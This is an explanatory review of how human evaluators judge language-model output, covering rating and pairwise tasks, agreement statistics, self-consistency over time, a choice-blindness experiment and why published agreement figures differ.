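# Human evaluators of generated text: inconsistency, order bias and seeing patterns in noise

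## What human evaluators do and what "gold standard" means

Human evaluators, also called annotators, raters, labelers or crowd workers, read text that a language model has written and rate it, compare it with another text, mark its mistakes or describe a pattern in it. Developers use their answers to rank and train models, and researchers use them to check automatic methods of scoring text. The human answer usually counts as the correct one. But evaluators contradict themselves and one another, choose differently when the order of the texts changes, and sometimes find patterns in material that has none.

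### From one comparison to a trained model and a ranking

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected human judgments on about 40,000 pairs of model responses. The guidelines for evaluators include an example with the prompt "Who won the Euro 2024". Response 1 correctly names Spain but wrongly puts the final on July 13th in Munich. Response 2 names England, which is wrong, but gives the right date and city, July 14th in Berlin. The guidelines rank Response 1 higher, even though it contains two mistakes and Response 2 only one, because the user asked who won.

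An evaluator working on such a pair may check facts with a search engine but may not consult a language model. The evaluator first scores each response from 1 to 5 on five aspects, including correctness and overall helpfulness, and ticks boxes for specific faults ("Contains incorrect information" would apply to both responses here). Next, the evaluator makes the pairwise comparison, choosing the better of two responses to one prompt. The scale runs from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better) and has no zero, so the evaluator cannot call a tie. Finally, the evaluator justifies the choice in a sentence or two.

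Three to five people judge each pair independently. Suppose four evaluators answer −3, −2, −2 and 1. Wang and colleagues keep the three answers that are closest together, average them (−2.33) and round to −2, which means "Response 1 is better". This is the gold label, the answer that everyone who later uses the data treats as correct. The researchers discard the pair if the three closest answers span more than two points or if anyone has marked both responses as invalid.

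A reward model then learns from thousands of these labels to give the preferred response the higher score. NVIDIA's researchers used those scores to train a language model to produce higher-scoring responses. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the same sequence of ranking, combining, reward modelling and fine-tuning as the simplest form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

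Pairwise comparisons also produce public rankings. On the website Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each language model gets one score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. On the usual scale, which comes from chess ratings, a model that leads another by d points is expected to win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests.

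Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model appears in the ranking. Even so, the gaps at the top are narrow. For the week of November 16 to 22, 2026, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520. By the formula, a seven-point lead means winning about 51 contests in 100. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of one another, and IT之家 advises readers to treat gaps within the margin of error as ties.

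### Four kinds of task

In a rating task, the evaluator sees one text and gives it a number, often from 1 to 5 (a Likert scale) or from 0 to 100. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) cites a survey in which 82 of 147 studies of generated text used Likert scales. Researchers typically average the ratings and rank systems by the result. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) proves that this can rank the worse system higher even when the evaluator makes no mistakes. For example, an evaluator might privately value texts anywhere between 0 and 5 and round up to the next whole number. System X always writes texts worth 3.0, which get a 3. Half of system Y's texts are worth 2.1 and get a 3, and half are worth 3.1 and get a 4. Y's average rating is 3.5 against X's 3.0, although Y's texts are worth only 2.6 on average. Ethayarajh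 and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales for this reason.

Pairwise comparison avoids rounding judgments to points on a rating scale, and evaluators don't need to share a scale. But it doesn't show how good either response is, since one response can win even when both are poor. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add that a system that occasionally fails catastrophically can win more than half of its comparisons and still be the one people would rather not use.

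Error marking takes more work and gives more detail. It is most common in machine translation. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes how the field's main conference moved from ranking translations to rating them, and then adopted schemes in which evaluators highlight the faulty words. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), evaluators give each highlighted stretch an error category and a severity, from which a formula calculates a score. Under error span annotation (ESA), they mark errors without categorizing them, then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) calls the two schemes "de facto gold standards" of the conference's evaluations. A newer variant in *Contrastive ESA* (2026) shows several translations of the same document at once and defines what the scores mean. For instance, a score of 85 to 100% means that a translation needs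 little or no proofreading. Such detail is expensive. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a protocol for checking factual accuracy in which each 300-word text took an evaluator 20 to 30 minutes and cost about 30 US dollars.

In the last and most open task, researchers who study the insides of neural networks ask people to name the pattern that a group of texts shares. The instructions in *C²R* (2026) show evaluators documents with highlights on the words that activate one "neuron", a single unit of a network. The evaluator writes one sentence about what the unit responds to, such as verbs related to decision-making, then uses it to predict whether the unit will activate in each of 15 further documents. These predictions let the researchers check the description, which matters because the first step has no list of permitted answers and almost any set of texts will suggest some description to a willing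 reader.

### What goes into a judgment

Whatever the task, it helps to think of a judgment as a sum:

judgment = text quality + the evaluator's stable leanings + effects of presentation + random noise

The researcher wants to measure text quality. Stable leanings, such as general strictness or a taste for long answers, would still affect the same evaluator's rating of the same item a month later. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of one evaluator who uses only the bottom tenth of a 100-point scale while another stays in the top tenth. Effects of presentation come from the circumstances in which a text appears, such as its place on the screen or the texts the evaluator has just read. Noise is everything else, including skimmed paragraphs and misclicks.

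In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator's choice depends on the difference between two such sums. General strictness doesn't affect the choice, because it lowers both responses equally, but a taste for length does if one response is longer. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes the same distinction in a tutorial on generalizability theory, the branch of measurement theory that splits scores into components of this kind. It separates a rater's severity, which shifts all of that rater's scores together, from an interaction between rater and text, which can change which text scores higher. The tutorial deals with language models as raters, but the arithmetic also holds for people.

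The usual remedy for unreliable judgments is to collect several and average them. If n evaluators each judge an item m times, and their leanings and slips are independent, the variance of the average around its long-run value is

(variance of leanings) / n + (variance of noise) / (n × m)

Asking the same person again shrinks only the second term. Recruiting more people shrinks both, but the first term covers only the leanings that differ from person to person. If nearly everyone prefers a confident tone, text with that tone will get a higher average rating however many people take part.

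Averaging also fails to remove the effects of presentation when every evaluator sees the item in the same arrangement. Suppose that Response 1 is truly better by 0.5 points, that evaluators give whichever response is on the left an extra 0.7 points, and that Response 2 is always on the left. The average of a very large group will settle at 0.2 points in favour of Response 2, and adding evaluators will make this wrong result look more certain. If half of the group sees Response 1 on the left instead, the two bonuses cancel and the average favours Response 1 by 0.5 points.

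Discarding outliers, as Wang and colleagues do, is cruder than averaging because it removes real disagreements along with mistakes. The lone "1" among the four answers above could be a slip, or it could come from someone who thinks that a response with the wrong date and the wrong city deserves to lose.

An item may not have a single best answer, even for one person. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) therefore separates the set of answers an evaluator would consistently accept from the one answer they must give on a form. Someone who finds two options equally defensible must pick one, and may pick the other next time without either choice being an error.

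### Agreement, reliability and validity

Nobody can observe text quality directly, so researchers usually check the reliability of human judgments, meaning how consistently they give the same result when repeated. Researchers can show one evaluator the same item again (self-agreement) or show it to different evaluators (agreement between evaluators). The same formulas serve for both, and *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) is a current guide to them.

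Raw agreement, P_o, is the share of items on which two sets of answers match. It flatters evaluators, because two people who toss coins over pairs of responses will match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the evaluators achieved:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each evaluator uses each answer. If two evaluators agree on 70% of pairs and each chooses Response 1 half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. If both instead choose Response 1 in 80% of pairs, chance agreement rises to 68%, and the same raw agreement of 70% yields a kappa of about 0.06.

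Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance if everyone's answers were shuffled together. In the first case above, with 100 pairs, alpha is also about 0.40. Alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of evaluators, allows them to skip items, and lets the researcher decide how much each disagreement counts. With squared distances, for example, answers of −3 and −2 count as a disagreement of 1, and answers of −3 and 3 count as 36. Weighted kappa does much the same for two evaluators.

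A widely used convention from 1977 assigns verbal labels to kappa values and puts 0.40 at the upper edge of "fair". James warns that researchers do not universally accept such thresholds, and asks them to report confidence intervals, missing answers and how often each label occurs. The intervals can be wide. For the kappa of 0.40, the 95% interval is roughly 0.22 to 0.58 with 100 pairs and about 0.34 to 0.46 with 1,000. Kappa can also depend on whether researchers compute it before or after removing data. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 and credit it partly to having removed outlying answers and disputed pairs.

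If every pair has one correct answer, and two equally accurate evaluators make their errors independently, 70% agreement between them implies that each is right about 82% of the time. A majority vote of three such evaluators would be right about 91% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 95%. This is the argument for building gold labels from several imperfect judgments, and it depends entirely on the errors being independent. Evaluators who share a bias can agree on nearly everything because of it, and their majority vote will reproduce it.

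High reliability does not establish validity, which is how well a measurement captures the quality the researcher wants to measure. James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, while low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the text. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, for example, evaluators who consider two responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one. This rule makes evaluators agree more often by having them decide ties on length.

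The programming pairs in the same dataset show a larger gap. Evaluators agreed on them more than on any of the other three subsets, with a weighted kappa of 0.897. Yet a reward model trained only on those pairs chose correctly in just 54.8% of coding comparisons on JudgeBench, where chance is 50%. Wang and colleagues suspect that their labels measure something different from JudgeBench, which counts only whether the code is correct. They had also told evaluators to weigh comments and coding style, so the labels may still be valid for someone who wants readable programs.

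Researchers often have not settled what they want to measure, and no agreement statistic can fix that. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a review of 165 papers in which "fluency" covered 15 different criteria and more than half of 478 evaluation questions came without a definition of the quality being evaluated.

### Two meanings of "gold standard"

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky begin by observing that human ratings are the gold standard for generated text, a common view in the field. "Gold standard" can mean two things. Human judgment may be the best available measurement of a quality that exists whether or not anyone judges it. For example, Spain won Euro 2024 whatever evaluators answer, so their labels about who won are measurements. Or human judgment may define the quality, so that it can't be right or wrong about it, as when the question is which of two birthday poems people like better.

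Coyne makes the distinction more precise by describing three roles that evaluators can play in RLHF. Under *extension*, evaluators stand in for the developers and try to answer as the developers would. The standard is the developers' own view, and they may overrule an evaluator who misses it. OpenAI's researchers took this position in 2022 when they wrote of InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, that "we are aligning to our preferences". Under *evidence*, evaluators supply information the developers lack, which may be a fact or a community's opinion. Under *authority*, a representative group of evaluators decides how the system should behave, much as a small legislature would. Evaluators' own answers define what is correct only under authority. In the other two roles, evaluators measure something, even if it is other people's opinion.

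The choice affects how a researcher should treat disagreement. Where there is a fact to find, or a developer's view to match, disagreement looks like noise, and both majority votes and agreement statistics make sense. Where the target is the spread of opinion in a population, a 60–40 split is the finding, and reporting only the majority answer loses it. Coyne therefore advises against using agreement between evaluators to validate labels in that case, or where evaluators act with authority. Researchers often don't keep these cases separate. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the predecessor of NVIDIA's dataset, excluded pairs for which "the ground-truth preference cannot be confidently estimated". This wording implies that a true preference exists even when evaluators disagree, which is reasonable if they are reporting a fact, such as a football result, but doubtful if they are judging a poem.

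Whether human judgment measures text quality or defines it also affects whether anything could replace the evaluators. James argues that human labels can no longer serve as an unquestioned gold standard, because LLM judges (language models used as evaluators) match or exceed human reliability on several aspects of text quality. This argument has force only if human judgment is a measurement, which a better instrument could replace. If quality is defined as what people prefer, an LLM judge that departs from those preferences is wrong about them.

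Even under the second meaning, not every recorded answer is correct. A preference between two texts defines the quality, and a click is poor evidence of a preference if it would have gone the other way had the responses swapped places or had the same person seen them again a week later.

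## How consistent one evaluator is over time

The most direct way to test an evaluator's consistency is to show them the same item again. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) notes that researchers measure this self-agreement far more rarely than agreement between evaluators, although it helps to separate an evaluator's slips from real differences of opinion. A likely reason is that every repeated item takes the place of a new one.

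### Hidden repeats

In a hidden-repeat design, items the evaluator has already judged reappear unannounced among new ones. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used this design in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of the phrase "rather than", which is about seven times as common in language-processing papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. Two of the researchers labelled its use in 1,000 sentences as "annoying", "legitimate", "unsure" or "garbled", without knowing which year each sentence came from. They worked in two batches, and in each batch 40 items from early in a person's sequence reappeared later under new identifiers. The first evaluator gave 61 of the 80 repeats (76%) the same label as before, and the second gave 67 (84%).

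These sentences came from real papers, so language models had written at most some of them. A later set also included sentences from papers that GPT models had written from a title and abstract. On that set, each evaluator gave the same label again 80% of the time.

Disguising a repeated item matters because evaluators who recognize it may try to reproduce their earlier answer, and a delay before the repeat gives them time to forget that answer. In a pairwise comparison, the two responses should also stay in the same positions, because otherwise a changed choice could be due to either position or time.

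Eighty repeats give only a rough estimate of one evaluator's consistency. The 95% intervals run from about 66% to 84% for the first evaluator and from 74% to 90% for the second, so the second may not be more consistent than the first. Estimating a rate near 80% to within five points takes about 250 repeats.

The percentages also overstate both evaluators' consistency, because most uses of the phrase bothered neither of them and the usual answer is easy to repeat. The first evaluator found about 9% of all uses annoying, so around seven of the 80 repeats should have had that label the first time. Four "annoying" labels changed on the second showing. That is roughly half of the labels the study was mainly about, though with numbers this small the true share could be quite different. Most of this evaluator's other changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure".

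### What a self-agreement rate implies

Suppose an evaluator picks Response A with probability p whenever a certain pair comes up, and each choice is independent of the last. The chance of picking A both times is p², and the chance of picking B both times is (1 − p)². The probability s that the two answers match is therefore

s = p² + (1 − p)²

An evaluator who picks A nine times out of ten (p = 0.9) will give the same answer on two judgments of the same pair 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. This falls to 68% at p = 0.8 and 58% at p = 0.7, not far above the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Self-agreement drops this quickly because the two answers differ if either one is the evaluator's less likely choice.

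A researcher who has measured s can also work backwards:

p = (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2

Self-agreement of 68% thus corresponds to an evaluator who picks their favoured response 80% of the time. If that evaluator chooses A and B equally often across all pairs, chance agreement is 50% and Cohen's kappa is 2s − 1, where s is self-agreement. This gives 0.36, which is only "fair" on the 1977 scale.

The backward calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose an evaluator always makes the same choice on half of the pairs and chooses at random on the other half. Self-agreement will be 75%, and the formula will give p = 0.85. But the evaluator picks the favoured response only 75% of the time on average, so when pairs differ in difficulty, the formula gives an upper limit on that average. Memory also inflates the result. If evaluators repeat their earlier answer from memory on a quarter of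 the pairs, a true p of 0.8 produces self-agreement of 76% instead of 68%.

Consistent answers aren't necessarily right, since someone who always picks the longer response will never contradict themselves. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labelled the same 50 research papers twice, and the model's labels changed less. The paper warns that a model can be this consistent while repeating the same bias in every run.

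### Clear and close choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closest to ordinary preference collection. Participants supplied questions they had once asked ChatGPT and compared two answers to each. The same model wrote both answers, but it had access to facts about the participant, such as their job or recent events in their life, for only one of them. Participants rated one answer "much better" or "slightly better", or the two "about the same". Three days later, ten of them judged pairs they had seen before, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

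Participants repeated strong preferences more often than weak ones. They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first called "much better" (74%) and 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better" (59%). By the formula, these rates correspond to picking the favoured response about 85% and 71% of the time. The conversion is approximate because some of the changes were moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. With only ten people and 75 comparisons, the gap between strong and weak preferences could be due to chance, although it is in the expected direction.

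The researchers dealt with the problem by training and testing their reward model only on the "much better" pairs, which left 291 of the 673 pairs on which people had expressed a preference. The remaining labels are probably more dependable, but they exclude the close calls, which a developer choosing between two good models often wants to know about.

Another remedy is to ask the same person several times. For an evaluator with p = 0.8, the majority of three answers falls on the favoured side 90% of the time, and two such majorities match 81% of the time, compared with 68% for two single answers. This takes three times as many judgements, and it doesn't help when the evaluator is equally likely to choose either side, because a tie then describes their view better than either choice.

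*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports much more consistent evaluators. They rated how similar two model responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. Every second rating was within one point of the first. The evaluators were evidently paying attention, since they also gave the top score to 46 of 48 pairs in which the two responses were identical. Still, "within one point" is a lenient standard, because two ratings picked at random would meet it 52% of the time. Similarity is also easier to judge consistently than preference, because it doesn't depend on which response comes first and evaluators don't have to decide what makes an answer good.

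### Sharp and vague categories

How consistently a person labels texts depends heavily on how sharply the labels divide the material. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024) had one person sort 339 news articles twice into 17 topics, such as sport, weather and politics, without seeing the earlier labels the second time. Krippendorff's alpha between the two rounds was 0.80 for this person and 0.93 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The articles came from ordinary websites and were not generated text, so this is a benchmark for reading in general.

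In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) found much lower self-agreement on AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence an adolescent. The 25 evaluators marked which of 20 influence techniques they saw in each dialogue. After two weeks of labelling other dialogues, they labelled their first 30 again from scratch. An answer could name several techniques, so the researchers scored partial matches. If an evaluator first answered "flattery" and "liking" and later answered "flattery" and "labeling", the answers share one technique out of three and count as two-thirds different.

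The average alpha was 0.44, with 0.51 among psychologists and communication experts and 0.39 among teachers, parents and adolescents. Consistency also varied widely by technique. Evaluators kept 75% of their labels for "door-in-the-face", which means making an outrageous request first so that the real one seems modest, but only 41% for "liking", which has no such recognizable sequence of events.

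Labelling text usually involves deciding both where a segment begins and what to call it, and Shvets measures the consistency of each decision separately. One expert reader divided English translations of three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact", "disruption" or "return". The reader did this three times per myth, with five weeks to ten months between readings. Depending on the myth, kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for the positions of the boundaries and between 0.17 and 0.29 for the functions.

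In two of the myths, the reader used much the same sequence of functions each time but began them one step earlier or later, as if unsure when "disruption" gives way to "negotiation". The evidence comes from one person reading ancient stories, and the seven functions had names but no definitions, which may largely explain the low figures. Unfamiliarity with the scheme can't explain them, since the reader had invented it.

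Evaluators of machine translation face the same two decisions when they mark errors. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), which introduced the scheme of that name, had evaluators annotate the same translated documents again two months later. It compared the two rounds by the evaluators' scores, whether they marked any error in the same passage, and whether their marks overlapped and had the same severity. Comparing these separately can reveal which part of a judgment changed, while comparing only overall scores would not.

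### Noise, drift and learning

An evaluator's answers can change at random or because the evaluator's standard has moved. Random changes go in both directions about equally often, while a moving standard makes most of the changes go the same way. In the study of "rather than", the first evaluator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like noise. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it, which is too few to interpret.

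The evaluators' labels on new sentences gave better evidence of drift. The second evaluator found 5.6% of uses from 2026 annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The first evaluator's rate stayed at about 11.5% in both batches but rose to 17.9% in the later set. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that this evaluator had become sensitized to the phrase. Such drift would distort a comparison if people judged one model's output in the first week and another's in the third. The researchers reduced this problem by shuffling sentences from all sources together, so that rising annoyance affected every source alike.

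Unless evaluators judge the same items again, drift is hard to tell apart from a change in the task. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes "cognitive drift" in three people who evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted answers that were well written but wrong. However, every round had new questions and a new form. In the first round, the evaluators scored separate criteria from 1 to 5. In the last, they gave a yes or no about errors, and the questions referred to charts and events that did not exist. The evaluators may have become less careful, or the last questions may have been more misleading.

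Some changes in an evaluator's answers are improvements. In the second round of Markiewicz and colleagues' study, evaluators were faster and more certain of their answers, and they often replaced the broad label "liking" with the more specific "labeling". Markiewicz and colleagues point out that if the evaluators had agreed perfectly with their earlier answers, they could not have learned anything between rounds.

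The researchers also tested whether the second-round labels were better. They gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and measured how well its labels matched the evaluators' labels for the main set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was 0.536 with second-round examples and 0.521 with first-round ones. This small gain may not be due to better labels. Between the first round and the main set, the researchers held a session to answer evaluators' questions. The second-round and main labels both came after it, so they may match better because they follow the same understanding of the task, even if that understanding is no more accurate.

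The choice of items to repeat can also make evaluators look less consistent than they are. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, asked evaluators to rate ordinary web and news texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again. Their first and second scores correlated at only 0.58 and 0.42. But the researchers had picked 220 of these texts because the original scores differed widely. Texts picked this way include some that were rated wrongly by accident as well as some that are hard to rate, and an evaluator is unlikely to make the same accidental mistake twice on the same text. In the second round, the two evaluators' scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, which is higher than either evaluator's correlation with their own earlier scores.

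An evaluator's self-agreement can also decline as the gap between ratings grows. Markiewicz and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Abercrombie and colleagues that found this for hate speech labels. Self-agreement measured in one afternoon is therefore a poor guide to consistency over a project that runs for months.

### Wu's choice blindness experiment

When an evaluator repeats an answer, the choice is stable, but the view behind it may not be firm. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, investigated this through choice blindness, in which people don't notice that the option presented as their choice is the one they rejected. Psychologists demonstrated it in 2005 by asking people to choose between two faces and then secretly swapping the faces. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and they gave confident reasons for choices they had never made.

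Wu recruited 50 people online. Each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic. After ten of these choices, Wu showed the participant a new page with a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. On four of those ten pages, the response was the one the participant had just rejected. The pages had no A or B label and did not show the other response.

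One participant, for example, compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that mentioned an association with the planet Venus. On the next page, the participant praised the other explanation, which wrongly states that Lucifer is a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, with a 95% interval of 86% to 94%. That interval is probably too narrow, because each participant had four swaps and some people were more likely to detect them than others. All 18 detections came from 11 participants, and the other 39 detected none.

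The figure depends on the coding rule. A swap counted as detected only if the participant's written reason explicitly said that the response on the page was not the one they had chosen. Criticizing the response was not enough. Two language models applied this rule and never disagreed. But 20 of the 50 participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Eleven objected at least once, and another nine never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. Some of those nine may have noticed at the time and said nothing, and others may have become suspicious only in hindsight.

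Wu also examined what each written reason was about. Language models sorted the reasons, followed by a manual check:

| What the written reason refers to | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself ("This is not the answer I selected") | 18 | 9.0% |
| The response that the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

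The 91% overstates how often participants lost track of their preference, because it includes the 69 cases in the second row, where they raised no objection but gave reasons that fit only their original choice. These participants may have written from memory without reading the page closely, or noticed the mismatch and taken it for a glitch, but either way they still knew which response they preferred. Participants clearly adopted the rejected response in 42 cases. Adding all 71 cases with vague reasons brings the total to 113, so the share of swaps in which people adopted the rejected response is between 21% and 57%.

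The experiment also doesn't show that the labels were wrong. Participants made their choices before the swap, and in ordinary preference collection nobody swaps the responses afterwards. Wu argues that people who notice a swap without objecting "produce the same corrupted training signal" as people who don't notice. That would be true only if something changed the label after the choice. A separate experiment in the paper trains reward models on deliberately reversed labels, which measures the effect of wrong labels but not how many there are.

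It is also unclear how strongly participants preferred the responses they chose, because Wu did not ask. Their choices matched the dataset's published labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close, and a swap between two nearly equal responses is easy to miss. The second page also made swaps harder to detect than on professional platforms, which often keep both responses in view, as Wu acknowledges.

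The experiment is more informative about written reasons, which many projects collect, including NVIDIA's. In Wu's data, evaluators' reasons for swapped responses were about as long as their reasons for responses they had actually chosen, and took about as much time to write. If people can readily explain why they chose a response they rejected, a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the evaluator had those reasons in mind when choosing.

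The obvious next test is to combine the two methods by showing the swapped pairs again later as hidden repeats. People with a settled preference should return to their original choice. Wu leaves the stability of repeated choices to future work. In earlier research on faces, which Wu cites, people's later choices shifted towards the face they had been led to believe they preferred.

### Preferences formed while answering

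Psychologists have proposed that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, out of whatever they notice at that moment. This would explain why close choices are so unstable, which would be surprising if people simply reported preferences they already had. An evaluator notices the advantages of a much better response every time, but when two responses are nearly equal, the choice may depend on whether the evaluator happens to notice a clumsy sentence in one or a missing detail in the other.

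If people form preferences in this way, how a question is asked should influence the answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used this influence to try to make people's choices fit the formula assumed by a learning algorithm. Such an algorithm has to assume some formula for what people compare when they choose, which might be the points two players score or the quality of the players' decisions. The researchers displayed extra information, trained people to apply the formula, and reworded the question.

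Rewording the question moved choices towards either of two formulas, but the effect was statistically significant only for some formulas in some settings. Displaying the extra information was a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the reward function, which in practice is what researchers are trying to learn. The tasks involved sequences of decisions, not text. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that language model training mostly treats a response as a single step, where the differences between such formulas largely disappear. The size of these effects therefore doesn't carry over to comparisons of chatbot answers, though the wording of the question probably makes some difference there too.

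Whether such influence is a fault depends on what the evaluators are for. If they stand in for the developers, the role Coyne calls extension, they need to be taught the developers' standard. If they are supposed to supply evidence of what people want, the same training replaces the preferences the researcher was trying to measure.

Measuring self-agreement can't detect this kind of influence, which may even increase self-agreement. Suppose an evaluator would pick Response A with probability 0.4 under a neutral question and 0.8 under a leading one. Under the neutral question, the evaluator slightly favours Response B and agrees with themselves 52% of the time. Under the leading question, they favour A and agree with themselves 68% of the time. Hidden repeats that use the leading question both times would therefore make the evaluator look more reliable. Only comparing answers between the two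 wordings would show that the question had changed the answer.

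## How far evaluators agree with one another

Two people judging the same texts can disagree because each makes mistakes and changes their mind, and also because they want different things. Evaluators therefore usually agree with each other less than they agree with their own earlier judgments, and a low agreement figure isn't enough to tell which cause is responsible. Published figures for model outputs range from barely above chance to almost perfect agreement. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers collected, filtered and counted the answers.

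### Agreement on model outputs

Agreement on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset is among the lowest. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowd workers chatted with a model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. Anthropic let the workers decide what "helpful" meant and vetted them by the quality of their writing, not their labels. Their choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, which the paper calls poor. In 2026, the 50 people in Wu's choice blindness experiment matched the published labels 56.1% of the time.

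*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports higher agreement among 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared six models' answers to 80 questions. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the individual answers behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been available only as combined labels. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6.

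| Data | Whose answers | What they judged | Ties | Agreement | Chance removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers and Anthropic researchers | Pairs of chatbot replies | None in the dataset | 63% | No |
| HH-RLHF, in Wu | New participants and the published labels | Pairs from the same dataset | None | 56.1% | No |
| MT-Bench | Mostly graduate students | Answers from six models | Counted | 63% | No |
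| MT-Bench | The same people | The same answers | Left out | 81% | No |
| MultiPref, in Zhang and colleagues | Four evaluators per pair | Pairs of responses | Counted | 0.268 | Yes |
| HelpSteer2, in Zhang and colleagues | Three to five per pair | Responses scored separately | Counted | 0.389 | Yes |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Three to five per pair | Pairs of responses | Not allowed | 0.489 raw, 0.878 filtered | Yes |
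| HelpSteer3-Preference, in Wang and colleagues | Three to five per pair | Pairs of responses | Not allowed | 0.890 filtered | Yes |
| *TASTE* | AI safety researchers | Research proposals | Left out | 77% filtered | No |

The decimals are weighted kappas. The percentages can't be compared with them, or with one another, until they are corrected for chance agreement. For example, agreement was 63% in both HH-RLHF and MT-Bench with ties. Random choices would agree 50% of the time in HH-RLHF, so 63% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26. MT-Bench evaluators could also call a tie, which lowers chance agreement to 33%, so 63% there corresponds to about 0.45. The same conversion gives 0.62 for MT-Bench without ties, 0.54 for TASTE and 0.12 for Wu's participants.

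### Why the figures differ

Leaving out ties raises agreement between evaluators in MT-Bench by 18 percentage points. It also shrinks the data from 721 votes to 479, and the counts imply that when one evaluator called a tie, the other did too only about a quarter of the time. Evaluators often agree on which answer is better but not on how close two answers must be to count as equal. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) found something similar when it compared an LLM judge with three people, each a native speaker of English, Korean or Chinese. Kappa was between 0.63 and 0.66, but where neither side called a tie, judge and human picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time. The paper concludes that disagreement is confined to the boundary between a tie and a win. That is a little too strong, because the two picked opposite winners in the other 7 to 12% of these comparisons.

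For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA ruled out ties so that evaluators would look harder for small differences. This meant that even evaluators who would otherwise have reported no difference had to choose. The averaged answer was still zero in 22% of the pairs.

Evaluators also agree less when the models being compared are close in quality. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 and the human evaluators agreed on about 70% of comparisons between models with similar win rates and on nearly all comparisons between models with very different ones. Agreement among people probably follows the same pattern, so a dataset that pits strong models against weak ones will make its evaluators look reliable. The models in MT-Bench ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, an early open model that won only a small share of its comparisons. Its figure of 81% agreement between human evaluators therefore probably overstates how often people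 would agree when comparing two of today's best models.

The same evaluators can agree more on some questions than on others, even about the same texts. In *PresenceBench* (2026), two evaluators both judged about 120 pairs of responses. Measured by Gwet's AC2, another coefficient that corrects for chance, their agreement was 0.959 on whether responses were correct, 0.884 on whether they were adequate, and 0.551 on which one won. AC2 stays high when nearly all answers fall into one category, so the first figure may be high partly because few responses were wrong. Still, choosing a winner means weighing several qualities against one another, and people can agree about each quality but disagree about how much each one matters.

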